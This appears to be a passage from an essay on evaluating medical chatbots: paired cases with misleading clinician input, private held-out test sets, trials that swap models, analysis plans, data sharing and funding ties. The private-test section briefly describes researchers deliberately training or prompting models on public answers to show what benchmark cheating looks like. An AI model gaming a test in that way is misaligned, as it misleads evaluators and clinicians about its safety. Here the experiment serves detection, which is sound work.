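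*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models the same cases with and without a clinician's misleading reasoning. The researchers counted how many of the clinician's harmful next steps appeared in each model's answer, then subtracted the number that had appeared without the clinician's input. This separates the effect of the misleading reasoning from mistakes the model would have made anyway. The study also found fewer harmful steps when the researchers kept only those that recurred in most of a model's repeated answers. For ten of the models, this removed every step echoed from the clinician that could have led to death.

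A clinical team could run a small version with 60 pairs of cases, adding a colleague's mistaken opinion to one case in each pair. Suppose that in 12 pairs only the answer with the opinion is unsafe, and in 2 pairs only the answer without it is. If the opinion had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 77 experiments. That would be good evidence of an effect from 120 answers, fewer than the Suzhou study had. The team should also ask some of the unchanged questions twice to see how much the advice varies by itself.

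Researchers can also change a feature that should not affect the answer. For each NOHARM case, specialists chose ten changes that would not alter their recommendations, such as adding an irrelevant past illness. Wu and colleagues report that every model did worse on these variants. However, they plotted each case's worst score against the number of variants, and the worst of several scores tends to fall as their number grows, even if the answers vary only by chance. Comparing these results with repeated answers to the original case would separate the effect of the changes from that of chance.

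### Repeating a private test on each new model

To show whether models are improving, a team has to keep its test fixed and its questions private.

Wu and colleagues published 30% of NOHARM and kept 70% private. To see what cheating would look like, they trained one model on the public cases and gave another the public answers in its prompt. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern. This split lets outsiders inspect part of the test while the rest remains usable. MedHELM likewise keeps 14 of its 35 datasets private, partly to protect patients.

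The questions are hard to keep private because every test sends them to the company that runs the model. Wu and colleagues asked the makers of the commercial tools for access with no data storage. A team that uses the public chat page has less control over what the company keeps.

Repeating an automated test is cheap by the standards of medical research. Bedi, Cui and colleagues estimated that running all 35 MedHELM benchmarks costs at most $805 to $1,806 per model, including the LLM graders. Having human raters grade 120 answers, at two minutes each, would take four hours per model.

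Raters' standards can change between tests, however, and a more lenient panel would make the newer model look better. To prevent this, a team can mix some of the old model's saved answers with the new ones and have the raters score them all without knowing which is which. If the old answers get higher scores than before, the new panel is more lenient.

### Trials in which the model can change

The Penda trial came out less than seven months before the planned closure of GPT-4o. It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o the trial tested. Agweyu and colleagues name a "May 2025 release", but that matches none of OpenAI's dated snapshots, and they had already enrolled their first patients in April 2025.

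Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose trials in which the model can be replaced. AI Consult would suit such a trial because it consists of a general model and a long prompt, so Penda can switch models without retraining anything. The team would randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the tool and decide in advance when to replace the model. For example, a new model might have to match the old one on 300 past visits without producing more unsafe alerts. The trial would then test the tool together with its rule for updates, so the result could still be useful after any one model is replaced.

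If the model changes during a trial and only the second model helps patients, the overall result won't show the effect of either. Comparing the periods before and after the change is also unreliable, because other things change too. In the 2025 Penda study, the tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month and by 12.7% afterwards, though it used GPT-4o in both periods. Penda had meanwhile made the tool faster and coached its clinicians. If it had also changed the model, readers might have credited the new model with the improvement. A fair comparison would randomly assign clinicians to the old or new model for a few weeks, though each group would be smaller.

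A team could also test a replacement model using the "shadow mode" in Penda's software, which analyses a visit and saves its alerts without showing them to the clinician. Penda used this mode for the control group, but a new model could run in it while clinicians keep using the current one, and experts could then compare the two models' alerts. This would add no risk for patients, but it wouldn't show how clinicians would react to the new alerts.

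### Analysis plans and shared data

A study with five chatbots and six measures of quality allows 60 comparisons between pairs of chatbots. Even if the chatbots were equally good, about three of these comparisons would be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Researchers can guard against reporting only the significant ones by registering an analysis plan before they collect any answers. The plan should specify the main measure, the number of questions and attempts, and how they will handle refusals and disputed scores.

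The Penda trial shows how a public protocol helps readers. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre that supports three of the trial's authors, put a secondary result in the headline of its news item, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Readers can check the protocol and see that the main outcome was treatment failure, which did not improve significantly in the trial.

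Results would also be easier to combine if studies measured the same outcomes. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies that compared clinicians with and without an LLM, but could combine only two of them on diagnostic accuracy. Their combined estimate was a 59% rise in accuracy, with an interval from a 92% fall to a 32-fold increase. They recommend registered trials at several centres with a shared set of core outcomes.

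The most useful thing to publish after the study is a file with one row for each rating. Each row would contain the exact prompt, the model and date, the full answer, a code for the rater, every score and any comment. Readers could then recalculate the agreement between raters or combine several small studies. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the clinicians' notes, the model's advice and the experts' raw scores for 2,000 visits, with patients' identities removed.

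Sharing real records, unlike invented questions, risks revealing who the patients are. Penda trains its staff to leave identifying details out of their notes, but reviewers still found possible identifiers in about five of every 10,000 notes. Publishing a transcript also makes its question unsuitable for a private test. A team that wants both public transcripts and a private test can publish some questions with every answer and score, and only the scores for the rest.

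### Who would do the work and who would pay

Clinicians are most valuable for the work only they can do, such as choosing realistic questions, writing the grading criteria and settling disputed answers. Machine learning researchers could draw the sample, query the models through an API, check any LLM grader and analyse the results. Clinical teams usually do all of this themselves.

Hospitals could also build a test together. If ten teams contributed 30 questions each and agreed on one set of instructions and criteria, they would have a test of 300 questions, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points at 80% accuracy. Each team would give up some freedom and probably first authorship, which may be why this is rare.

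Journals could encourage such work by asking for the file of individual ratings along with the reporting checklist, accepting studies based on their plans before the results are known, and publishing short updates when a team repeats its test on a new model.

Developers could keep old versions of their models available for research, promise not to store test questions, and help pay for studies. But their help creates a conflict of interest, and most of the large projects have some tie to a company that makes or sells models.

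| Project | Who built or ran it | Funding and ties to companies |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI, with 262 physicians | OpenAI also sells models that it tests |
| MedHELM | Mostly researchers at Stanford and Microsoft | Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models |
| NOHARM | Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions | University and US government grants; three authors have consulted for Google or Google DeepMind |
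| Penda study, 2025 | Penda Health and OpenAI | OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis |
| Penda trial, 2026 | Researchers in Kenya and the UK, with Penda staff | Gates Foundation; OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the trial |

The arrangement in the 2026 trial is the better model for future work, because the company contributed resources but had no say over the analysis. It doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since two authors hold stock options in Penda.

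### Why small exploratory studies should continue

Large tests contain only what their designers thought to include. *ClinConsensus* points out that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China, and similar gaps must exist for many countries, languages and rare diseases. A pediatrician who notices that a chatbot gives odd advice about a local vaccine schedule can document the problem within a week, while a large project might take a year to add the topic or might never add it.

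Small studies can also show whether a larger one is worth the money and what it should examine. Before the research described above, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version of AI Consult. They found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess, though the harm rate could still have been as high as about 3%. The reviewers also noticed that clinicians often ignored correct advice. The early version ran only when clinicians asked for help, which they did in only about 60% of visits, so Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically.

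This kind of exploratory study doesn't need a large panel or a ranking of chatbots. If the failures it finds look serious, other teams can write paired cases to find the cause, or add the questions to a test they repeat on every new model.
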